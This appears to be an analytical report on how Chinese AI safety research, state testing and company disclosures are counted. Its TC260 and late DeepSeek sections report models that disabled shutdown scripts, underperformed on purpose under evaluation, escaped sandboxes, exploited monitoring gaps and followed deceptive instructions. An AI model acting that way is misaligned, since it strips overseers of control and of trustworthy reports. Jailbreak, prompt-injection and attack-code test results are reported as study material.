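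*基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展*, on the ethical risks of AI, compared papers in CNKI and Web of Science for 2014–2024. Output grew slowly and then rapidly in both, but the study describes China's volume as still catching up with the international level. This is a reason not to assume that a huge safety literature exists in Chinese that English-language data miss. Chinese authors wrote more about ethics in education and ethical governance, while foreign authors wrote more about medical ethics, mental health and uses of the technology. Over time, Chinese work moved from technical development towards ethical norms and shared values, and foreign work moved from ethical frameworks towards improving algorithms and managing risk.

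Governance research is harder to count because 人工智能治理 (AI governance) can mean either governing AI or using AI to govern. A paper on a city's automated complaints system is about the second and may have nothing to do with safety. Lai Xianjin (赖先进, 2022) separates the two in *人工智能治理研究的发展态势与展望*, a comparison of core-journal articles in CNKI and Web of Science. Lai found rapid growth in both languages, but the Chinese articles clustered around government and social administration and the English ones around conventional management. *人工智能与公共治理*, a review of a decade of Chinese and foreign articles on AI and public governance, makes the same distinction. A search for 人工智能治理 would return both kinds of paper, and someone would have to read the abstracts to tell them apart.

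*Anquan* also covers workplace safety. *基于CiteSpace的智慧安全研究进展可视化分析* examined 148 core-journal articles on 智慧安全 ("smart safety") from 2003 to 2023. The main themes include smart cities, smart mines, information security and public safety. A sensor system that warns miners of danger falls outside ETO's definition. A CNKI search that combined words for "intelligent" and *anquan* would find many such papers, so the total would be a poor measure of research on the safety of AI itself.

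### Three articles

*人工智能安全研究综述* ("Review of Artificial Intelligence Security Research") surveys threats to AI systems and ways to counter them, drawing on Chinese and foreign papers. It is meant as a reference for researchers and developers, and it can be useful to Chinese engineers even if it contains no new experiments. It would probably fit ETO's definition if the threats include attacks that make models fail. The English-only rule would not exclude it, because it has an English abstract.

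A more recent example is *数智赋能的生成式人工智能(GenAI)安全治理研究现状计量分析*, a 21-page article by Chen Lu and Chen Fang (陈璐, 陈方, 2026) in the journal 科学观察 ("Science Observation"). It quantitatively analyzes research on governing the *anquan* of generative AI. The English title uses "Security" for *anquan*, so a keyword rule for "AI safety" would miss it.

The third article, *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* by Ge Huilin, Xie Guo and colleagues (葛慧林, 谢国, 2025), is about global AI governance policy and appeared in 中国科学基金, a journal about Chinese science funding. They analysed 920 papers from Web of Science and grouped them under ethics, law and policy, and technical challenges. For future work, they recommended managing privacy and data security throughout a system's life, standardising algorithmic transparency, using AI to help govern AI, and building a global framework for value alignment more quickly. Three of the five authors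 work in the information sciences department of the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

This article is policy research, so it probably wouldn't add to the Almanac's total even with perfect coverage. But unlike a typical technical paper, it records what staff at a major research funder consider worth studying. An analyst who wanted to know whether Chinese institutions take value alignment seriously would learn more from it than from finding that China's share of papers is a percentage point higher.

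Three articles can't represent a whole literature, and reviews are easier to find than original experiments because review titles name the entire field. A paper that tests a defence for a face-recognition system might have neither 人工智能 nor 安全 in its title.

### Does the important work appear in English anyway?

One could argue that the gap hardly matters for research on advanced models, because machine-learning researchers compete to publish at a few international conferences and post their papers on arXiv. Chinese journals would then be left with surveys, policy articles, applied security and domestic engineering.

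The conference data support much of that argument. Schoeberl and colleagues examined 88,305 papers from leading AI conferences since 2010. About a quarter had an author at a Chinese institution, but only 1% had a title or abstract in Chinese. The share with Chinese text was 2% on arXiv and 21% in CSET's full corpus. In the AI Index comparison, adding Chinese keywords greatly increased China's lead in journal articles but not in conference papers. CSET also notes that private AI labs often use arXiv to report their latest results.

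Part of this evidence is circular, however. The leading conferences on CSET's list are international meetings that work in English, so their low share of Chinese text is expected and doesn't show how much good work other Chinese researchers send elsewhere. Incentives to publish in Chinese may also differ between a machine-learning laboratory and a state institute that tests industrial systems.

The argument also depends on the purpose of the count. Concordia AI's monthly totals probably miss little from Chinese journals, because researchers working on frontier models mostly publish in English. ETO's broader count treats all articles equally, whether they report a breakthrough or review the work of others. If it includes an American team's survey of attacks on image classifiers but excludes a Chinese team's because of where it appeared, the comparison is skewed, even if both surveys are modest.

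Much of the Chinese-language material described here would not qualify even for the Almanac. ETO would leave out papers on smart mines and on using AI in government, and probably most of the policy literature. The papers most likely to raise China's total are technical studies and surveys on robustness, bias or explainability in Chinese computing and engineering journals. To estimate their number, someone would need to draw a random sample of AI papers from those journals and apply ETO's definition to each one. Totals from the Chinese studies of generative AI, ethics and governance can't provide that figure, because those studies map the themes of articles found by keyword.

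## What do government and standards bodies publish?

A Chinese journal article usually has an entry in CNKI, but a test report from a state institute may not appear in any scholarly database, because the institute can put a PDF on its website and announce it on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Restoring CNKI to the MAC or dropping ETO's English-only rule would therefore not add such reports, some of which are already in English.

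### Who issues the documents, and where

Most of these documents come from bodies under two parts of the central government. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, guides TC260's work on AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) oversees CAICT and has its own AI standards committee. That committee published a guide to safety standards for industry in July 2025, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a review of AI safety governance. The police play a smaller part. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models, published an AI security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security in December 2024, according to Ding in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*.

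Companies help write many of these documents. TC260 names 22 organisations as drafters of its *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI. They include two state-owned banks, several government testing centres and six technology companies, among them Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group. These documents can therefore contain knowledge that a company never publishes under its own name, although readers can't tell which company supplied what.

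State-backed laboratories publish more like universities. Concordia AI describes a paper from Shanghai AI Lab on AgentDoG, a monitor that flags unsafe behaviour by AI agents and diagnoses its cause. The laboratory openly released the models and a benchmark of 500 human-checked agent interactions. State-owned companies do this too. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's models at China Unicom, a telecoms company, and posted their paper, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, on arXiv. State ownership alone evidently doesn't keep safety work out of English-language data. The gap is more likely to affect bodies that write mainly for officials and companies.

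The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that includes CAICT, held a meeting on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the meeting, CAICT and several other institutions released a framework of voluntary safety commitments. CAICT also runs a website on an earlier set of commitments, where 18 companies have described 43 of their safety practices. These descriptions are company statements, not test results that CAICT has checked.

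New documents often appear first at conferences and in state media. TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week. The ceremony took place in Jinan, Shandong province, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Xinhua news agency's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), credits the CAC's WeChat account. A state television interview then appeared on a Hangzhou news site, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), and on a site for Chinese readers in Canada, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Anyone gathering such announcements by hand would have to remove many duplicates.

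### CAICT's safety tests

CAICT does the most testing of the bodies described here. In its January 2026 review, CAICT reports that its AI Safety Benchmark, the joint project with an industry alliance, has over a million test items, more than 20 attack methods and more than 30 participating organisations to date. The items cover over 30 risk types under three headings: legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics. A new version, drawn up in 2025, has five parts, which cover content, protection, applications, particular settings and frontier risks.

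Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that only CAICT was updating its benchmark regularly, with new results every quarter. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that handle images as well as text, using attacks such as prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in a model's input). It did not publicly link scores to companies. The next update, in May 2025, covered only hallucination (output that is false or doesn't match what the user supplied). Ding concluded in his newsletter, ChinAI, that the benchmark was shrinking.

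Ding later corrected that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT had also been testing models that write code. Ding reads Chinese and follows CAICT closely but still missed the results of this large set of tests, so an automatic search of scholarly databases has little chance of finding them.

CAICT released the ratings in July 2025. It had tested 15 open-weight models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. In a November 2025 report, it published what Concordia AI calls the first full results of its coding-model evaluations.

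To build the coding tests, CAICT turned code fragments from open-source projects into risky examples, then applied known attack methods to produce malicious instructions. The test set has more than 15,000 items across nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 attack methods. The evaluation covered writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and explaining code. CAICT looked for ordinary failures, such as faulty code, as well as help with malware and other misuse.

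CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. When asked to write code from descriptions, the models gave people without expertise working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the output could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of malicious rewriting tasks. They also made errors when explaining code, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower.

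These are original experimental results about a serious risk, but they are hard to use in comparisons because, as ChinAI points out, CAICT leaves out the model names for most of them. Readers can't tell whether DeepSeek's two models were the most dangerous or among the safest. The averages are also hard to interpret. If CAICT gave every model equal weight, Alibaba's nine models would make up 60% of each average, so a figure like 32.7% might describe Qwen better than Chinese coding models in general.

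Another CAICT result is even harder to interpret. CAICT found that attacks designed to draw out harmful output increased it by 200% in an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. The rate therefore tripled, but it could have gone from 1% to 3%, which might be a minor weakness, or from 20% to 60%, which would make the model unsuitable for many public uses.

Some results identify the model tested. CAICT and Ant Group tested the full-size version of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found that 6% of its reasoning involved sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. This figure doesn't measure harmful answers, since a model can mention a sensitive subject while working out how to refuse a request. The sensitive categories may also include political subjects.

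The November 2025 report combines CAICT's own tests with work by others and policy advice. ChinAI's account of the report describes a Peking University finding that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree, or even random characters, could make R1 reason without stopping. Crediting this finding to CAICT as well would count it twice. The policy part ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. For example, data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe.

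CAICT's 44-page January 2026 review mostly covers policy, including foreign regulation, company management and safety practices in five industries, with only a few sentences on its own test data. It reports hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, all 15 models in the published comparison exceeded 10%, though rates varied widely. The review distinguishes between factual errors and answers that don't fit the user's input, but doesn't specify which kind the percentages measure.

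The same review's 41 footnotes cite nine arXiv papers, including foreign studies of models that deceive their testers. The review cites no paper for CAICT's own benchmark, coding tests or hallucination rates. If CAICT had an arXiv paper about its tests, the review would probably have cited it. ChinAI and Concordia AI don't mention a paper version either. This is only indirect evidence, since CAICT staff could have posted part of the work under another title, perhaps with university colleagues.

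### TC260's safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a non-binding document that lists risks and recommends responses. According to 杭州网, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, considers the framework's second version useful evidence of how Chinese policy specialists think about AI and a possible preview of technical standards.

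| Version | Released | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Two classes of risk: those inherent in AI and those from its use |
| 2.0 | 2025 | Wider effects on jobs and ethics, five levels of risk, and a principle on preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | Separate risk classes for agents and robots, and an appendix on managing agent risks |

China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) highlights TC260's warning in the first version that AI could become autonomous and try to seize control from humans. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second version grades risks from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

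TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers models that can act for themselves, and divides the risks of these agents into four groups. An agent might have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker might steal its credentials. It might misunderstand its task while planning, or rely on a tool that someone has tampered with. Its stored memories might also be false, corrupted or stolen. For robots, the framework lists deceptive sensor signals, physical injury, unhealthy emotional dependence and failures that spread through a group of machines.

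TC260 also describes models that gain access without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It gives three examples from what it calls industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after they were told to stop. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. Models trying to improve their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and entered real external systems. The passage summarises existing research, which TC260 did not conduct itself, and adds an official judgement about its importance.

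In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself in an accelerating cycle, and that people need to watch whether it will develop faster than they can predict and control it.

Other parts have little to do with AI safety as ETO defines it. TC260's supply-chain risks include the danger that some countries will use export controls to cut off chips and software. *Anquan* can reasonably mean national security here, but very few foreign researchers would call a chip shortage an AI safety problem. In the television interview on 华侨网, the presenter also points to stricter rules on how people download and use open-source models.

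Officials discussing the new version acknowledged weaknesses in Chinese testing. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, said that contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards all need regular professional tests. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the website of China's national radio broadcaster, reports these remarks and describes a plan to combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and inspections by regulators. Wang's comments suggest that some of the tests missing from the published record may not exist yet.

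The framework's 48 Chinese pages come with a full English version of about 80 pages, so language does not exclude it. ETO also holds TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in AGORA, its archive of AI laws and policies. But AGORA doesn't supply data to the Research Almanac, and ETO's safety classifier normally gives little weight to public policy. The official announcements of version 3.0 mention no arXiv paper. One would be surprising, because the framework contains no new experiments and is meant to guide companies and regulators.

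### The report on AI agents

TC260's 90-page report on agents, published in spring 2026, is closer to technical research. It divides what an agent does into perceiving, planning, remembering and acting, and looks for ways each could go wrong. TC260 derives the 11 threats from this analysis and proposes measures against each. According to Concordia AI, the main concerns are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260 also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

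The eight proposed standards are plans for later work, and TC260 wants to complete six of them within one or two years. They include rules for testing agents, connecting them securely, letting several agents work together and classifying applications by risk. A basic security framework is first on the list and will probably appear first. TC260 had already made agent safety one of its six AI safety priorities for 2026. Chinese authorities had also issued several hurried warnings about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that attracted wide attention early in the year.

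Much of what version 3.0 says about agents covers the same topics, including planning, tools and memory. TC260 may well have reused its earlier analysis. The report and the framework may therefore not be independent pieces of research, which matters when counting documents.

Concordia AI's summary mentions no experiments in the agent report. The report's threat analysis resembles a survey article, and ETO counts surveys that are mainly about safety. If the drafters had published it in an indexed journal with an English abstract, it might have added one paper to China's total. The list of future standards would not qualify by itself. Concordia AI doesn't mention an arXiv version, but the threat analysis would be easy to rewrite as a paper, and searching for the drafters' names would be the best way to look for one. Concordia AI joined TC260's AI safety working group in 2026.

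### The industry ministry's benchmark

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which works under the industry ministry, began recruiting companies and experts to build another safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the centre published its notice on a Monday and applications were due on Tuesday. An analyst who checked the site monthly could easily have missed the whole recruitment period.

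The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to test for 31 risks in five categories. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual or malformed inputs to find failures. Targets include hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards).

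So far this is a research plan with no results. It will leave two institutes under the same ministry with separate safety benchmarks. The centre wants a new benchmark because it considers current frameworks inadequate for complex governance needs. CAICT similarly complained in January that results from different institutions are hard to compare because the industry has not agreed on methods, data or measures. The new benchmark could make comparison even harder unless the two institutes coordinate.

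The centre's stated purpose is to help companies comply with the rules. Companies already have to test their models under a national standard, so some future results may go only to the company and the regulator. The centre could follow CAICT and publish totals without names, or publish a full comparison. Counting the announcement as a safety evaluation would credit China with work that may never become public.

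### Can readers abroad open the documents?

Foreign analysts can't download a public PDF directly if the site hosting it blocks visitors from abroad. The accounts of these documents by ChinAI and Concordia AI don't measure how often Chinese government sites do this. Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, has worked through Chinese-language reports from CAICT, so at least some of the material reaches readers in the United States, but this doesn't show how many other pages fail to load.

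To measure blocking, someone would need to request the same government pages from inside and outside China at the same times. They would need to repeat the test several times, because slow connections and temporary faults can look like deliberate blocks. Separate results for TC260, CAICT and the ministries would be more useful than one national rate, since each could have its own settings.

Copies reduce the risk of losing a document altogether. A financial information company's server holds the TC260 draft guide of January 2026, and ETO's archive contains the first safety framework as plain text. CSET has translated a Chinese guide to AI standards, but prominent documents are more likely to be copied and translated. A quarterly table of test results is much less likely to be translated than a national framework. Blocking would affect people who collect reports by hand more than it would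 affect ETO's Almanac.

### Do these documents count as research?

CAICT's coding tests are the best argument for counting government documents, but they have clear weaknesses. CAICT doesn't name the models, so other researchers can't check a rating against their own results. They could download Qwen, GLM or DeepSeek models and try to repeat the tests, but to repeat them exactly, they would need the prompts, the settings and the rules for deciding whether attack code works. The 32.7% figure also depends on what CAICT means by a person without expertise. An average user and a computer science student might get very different results.

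There is no sign that independent reviewers checked the work before publication. CAICT also has close relations with the companies it tests. It invites them to register for evaluations and gives them certificates, and its January 2026 review thanks Alibaba for support. Readers have few ways to tell whether a company influenced which results CAICT published or which names it left out. These relations don't prove that CAICT softened its ratings, and it did report that two models were high-risk.

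The lack of peer review is the weakest of these objections. Analysts already count unreviewed American preprints on arXiv, so it would be inconsistent to reject a Chinese institute's report because it wasn't peer reviewed. A better reason to exclude a report is that it doesn't describe its methods, provided analysts apply the same test to preprints.

In answer to the other objections, these reports contain results that may be available nowhere else. CAICT's coding evaluation alone covered 15 models, but a search for published results on specific models, like SemiAnalysis's, can't use results for anonymous models. Someone who relied on companies' disclosures could conclude that nobody had tested these models for malware, when a state institute had done so and found serious problems.

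The evidence supports including CAICT's test results in a study of what Chinese institutions know about AI risks. There is much less reason to add every government document to a count of research papers. The coding evaluation would probably meet ETO's definition of safety research, and the agent report might qualify as a survey, but the safety framework is mainly policy and the ministry's notice announces future work. The same rules would have to apply to other governments' test reports, such as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the United States and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

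Even a generous rule for counting government reports would change the totals very little. If Chinese government bodies issued 24 qualifying reports in a year, they would add about 2% to the average of roughly 1,130 Chinese safety articles a year in ETO's Almanac. A report can include results for 15 models and thousands of test prompts, yet it would count the same as a short conference paper about one model. For evaluations like CAICT's, the number of models tested and the risks covered are more informative than the number of documents.

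## How much company safety work is never published?

CAICT's reports show that someone tested the models, even when they leave out the names. But a company's own tests often leave no public record, so any estimate of how much of this work exists has to rely on the few results companies release and the tests Chinese rules require.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis's October 2026 review covers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it found specific results for a named model, so a general statement that a company had trained its model to be safe would not have counted. *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, lists the qualifying kinds of result: harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, and dangerous capabilities.

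| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Results out by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results out after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Results matched to a model, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| In neither the matched group nor the "no disclosure" group | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 16 late results come from SecurityLab, a Russian news site on computer security. The six and the 13 were calculated by subtraction. The 13 models probably had some safety information that did not meet the definition, such as results for a whole model family or a description of safety training without numbers. Even if all 13 had counted, the disclosure rate would have been only 5.1%.

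Late results took a median of 42 days to appear, and the slowest took 349. Some models released in the summer of 2026 may therefore still get results, which would make the count slightly too low for the newest models. Reasoning models don't seem to be a special case, since 93% of them have no published results, compared with 94.9% of the whole sample. SecurityLab nevertheless calls them the most noticeable gap because of that 93%.

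Of the nine sets of results available by launch, only four described how the model behaved in safety tests, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those capabilities.

The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a model. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each in under six years, even though several of them didn't exist in 2021. These can't all be flagships, so the list must include many smaller or specialised versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published safety results only for the largest, SemiAnalysis would record a rate of 12.5%, even if many users would consider the whole family tested. Counting families, or weighting models by number of users, might give a much higher figure.

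If SemiAnalysis relied on model pages and technical reports in English, it could have missed results that companies posted in Chinese, just as Ding missed CAICT's coding tests. The count of "no disclosure found" results is therefore an upper limit on how many models had no disclosure. Neither Russian account breaks the 31 results down by company, so one or two developers could be responsible for most of them.

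The comparison with American companies is only qualitative. According to ПРАЙМ, no major Chinese developer has released a frontier model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such reports. That difference is important, but American companies also leave safety work unpublished, and the 3.6% has no American counterpart. Producing one would require listing every model that Google, Meta and the others have released since 2021, including the small ones, and applying the same definition.

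### The tests that registration requires

TC260 set out the tests for registration in February 2024, in a technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks under five headings: eight on core socialist values, nine on discrimination, five on commercial violations, seven on the rights of individuals, and two on inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice.

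The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to do so. The main ones are:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
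| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. It includes ordinary questions about Chinese history, culture and the political system, which a nervous developer might otherwise block altogether.

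A company that does all this has to write thousands of questions, read thousands of answers and keep the question bank up to date. But a single pass mark across 31 risks can hide a complete failure on one of them. For 14 of the risks, including harm to someone's physical or mental health, the bank needs only 20 questions each. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten on each of these risks. A model could give dangerous answers to all ten questions on one risk and still score 99% if it got everything else right.

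None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. TC260 asked developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it didn't set a number of test questions or a pass mark for any of these. A company could therefore meet every numerical requirement without testing for catastrophic risk.

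TC260 has since turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. The July 2023 rules create the legal duty to do a security assessment, and the standard describes how to do one. In practice, a company that wants to register would find the standard hard to ignore, since officials need some basis for judging applications.

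The application goes to the provincial office of the CAC and then to the national one. It includes the company's assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their test results.

No rule requires companies to publish the results either, and they have good reasons not to. A list of blocked keywords and test questions would help users get around a chatbot's filters. It would also show in detail which political subjects a company considers dangerous, and that could embarrass both the company and the regulator. These motives are inferred, but they would be enough to explain why companies don't publish, even if every result were excellent. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* notes that Google switched off its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after it produced absurd results, and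 argues that the stakes are even higher for developers in China.

The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without registering it. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, similarly argues that regulation probably slows only developers aiming for public-facing products. The most advanced internal models could have the least required testing.

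Registration doesn't guarantee that a company follows the rules. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of inspections of registered AI services. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services had also failed to implement a general cybersecurity scheme.

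The bureau named no companies and didn't say how many it inspected. If the police chose companies they already suspected, the 60% figure would be a poor estimate for the whole industry. Some problems may also have arisen after registration. Still, companies must check their training data before they register, so a foreign analyst shouldn't assume that a registered service has clean data.

### How the company indexes grade silence

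Two American organisations publish scores that include Chinese companies. The more relevant scores are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts included Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

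| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | D+ | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D+ | B+ |

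Chinese companies may test their models more than their F grades for risk assessment suggest, because the graders could use only public material and companies' answers to a survey. The six indicators in that area include tests of dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. If DeepSeek had run a careful biological-risk test and kept it private, it would have received the same grade as if it had run none.

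The grades for current harms depend less on what companies disclose, because they draw partly on benchmarks that outsiders can run. Z.ai and Alibaba do much better there, ahead of Meta and of xAI and Mistral, which both got an F. The area also covers privacy, watermarking and military use, so the grades don't only measure how models behave. Still, it's hard to see how Z.ai and Alibaba could have done this well with no internal safety work.

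Z.ai's F for risk assessment is more informative than Alibaba's and DeepSeek's because, of the three, only Z.ai answered the survey. The survey had six questions about outside testing before release, so Z.ai had a chance to describe tests it hadn't published, and the experts still gave it an F. Z.ai might have withheld details from an American organisation, but the simplest explanation is that it did little of the testing the index covers.

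None of the three companies has published a safety framework, a document in which a company commits to looking for certain risks and responding in certain ways. The reviewers attribute the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. They call total reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. A Chinese framework exists, but Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote it, not a commercial developer.

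The grades have also fallen since the previous December, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D overall and Alibaba a D-. The reviewers give absolute grades, and the institute added two indicators on current harms, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company did less. Companies outside China also got poor grades, and the three that failed are American, Chinese and French. Six of the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis review, including ByteDance and Tencent, don't appear in the index.

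The other set of scores, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures whether companies disclose information about their data, computing power, models and users, so safety is only part of it. The December 2025 edition gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100, Alibaba 26, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, against an average of about 40. DeepSeek is about as open as OpenAI and Meta by this broader measure, so general secrecy can't fully explain why it publishes so little about safety.

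### DeepSeek's late results for R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with a technical report about how it had trained the model to reason. Within two weeks, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts from a public test set, and it blocked none. DeepSeek's own safety results appeared 240 days after the release, on 17 September, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. That delay was almost six times the median for late results in the SemiAnalysis review.

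The safety evaluation is in the paper's supplementary material. DeepSeek tested R1 with public benchmarks and 1,120 questions of its own, and also tested it in many languages and against jailbreaks. DeepSeek rates R1's own safety as moderate, roughly level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably higher when R1 is combined with the company's risk control system, which screens conversations separately from the model.

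That distinction matters because R1 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's own app includes the screening, but a company that runs R1 on its own servers gets only the model unless it builds similar screening. For eight months, those companies had no safety results from DeepSeek to help them decide whether they needed it.

The case shows that a company may have done safety work even if it has published none. An analyst who checked in August 2025 would have found no safety evaluation of R1 by DeepSeek and might have concluded that the company had never done one, but an evaluation published a month later would have shown that this was wrong.

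But the paper doesn't prove that DeepSeek ran these tests before launch. *Nature*'s news team reported that the authors added details about safety in response to reviewers' comments, so some of the work may have been done months after millions of people had started using the model. If so, peer review led to some of the testing as well as its publication. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, covers both the *Nature* paper and China's rules on testing before deployment. Those rules can explain why DeepSeek tested its chatbot before launch, but they don't show when it ran the evaluation in the paper.

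The supplement also shows how paper counts can miss such work even after it is published. A database would list the *Nature* article as one paper about training a model to reason, with no separate entry for the evaluation. A classifier like ETO's would be unlikely to label the article as safety research based on its title and abstract.

### Signs of internal work in 2026

More evidence of safety work inside the companies has since appeared. The Future of Life Institute reports that both the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models and the company's security team do safety work. It also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. At Z.ai, it found useful systems for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models used inside the company, and some safety research built into products.

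These brief judgements are partly based on what the companies say about themselves. They show that some people at Alibaba and Z.ai work on safety, but not how many there are or whether they can delay a launch.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model and found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. Somebody at DeepSeek presumably worked on those controls and checked whether they helped. Some of the improvement could instead come from better general training, since a model that follows instructions more reliably will often follow safety instructions too.

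The same tests found that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring, and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek's internal tests missed these problems or DeepSeek knew about them and released the model anyway.

Z.ai measured at least one dangerous capability of GLM-5.3 before release. When it announced the model in August 2026, it said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). But a high score on such a test is good publicity, and measuring a model's skill at security tasks is very different from asking whether it would help a criminal and what to do if it would.

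The security firm Irregular later investigated the risk itself. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

Open weights make this kind of outside check possible. The US government's CAISI has also used them, combining its own tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 with results Z.ai had reported. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and use them for defence. A company that thinks this way may see less need to publish its own tests. But outsiders can only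 start testing once the weights are public, when the company can no longer withdraw them.

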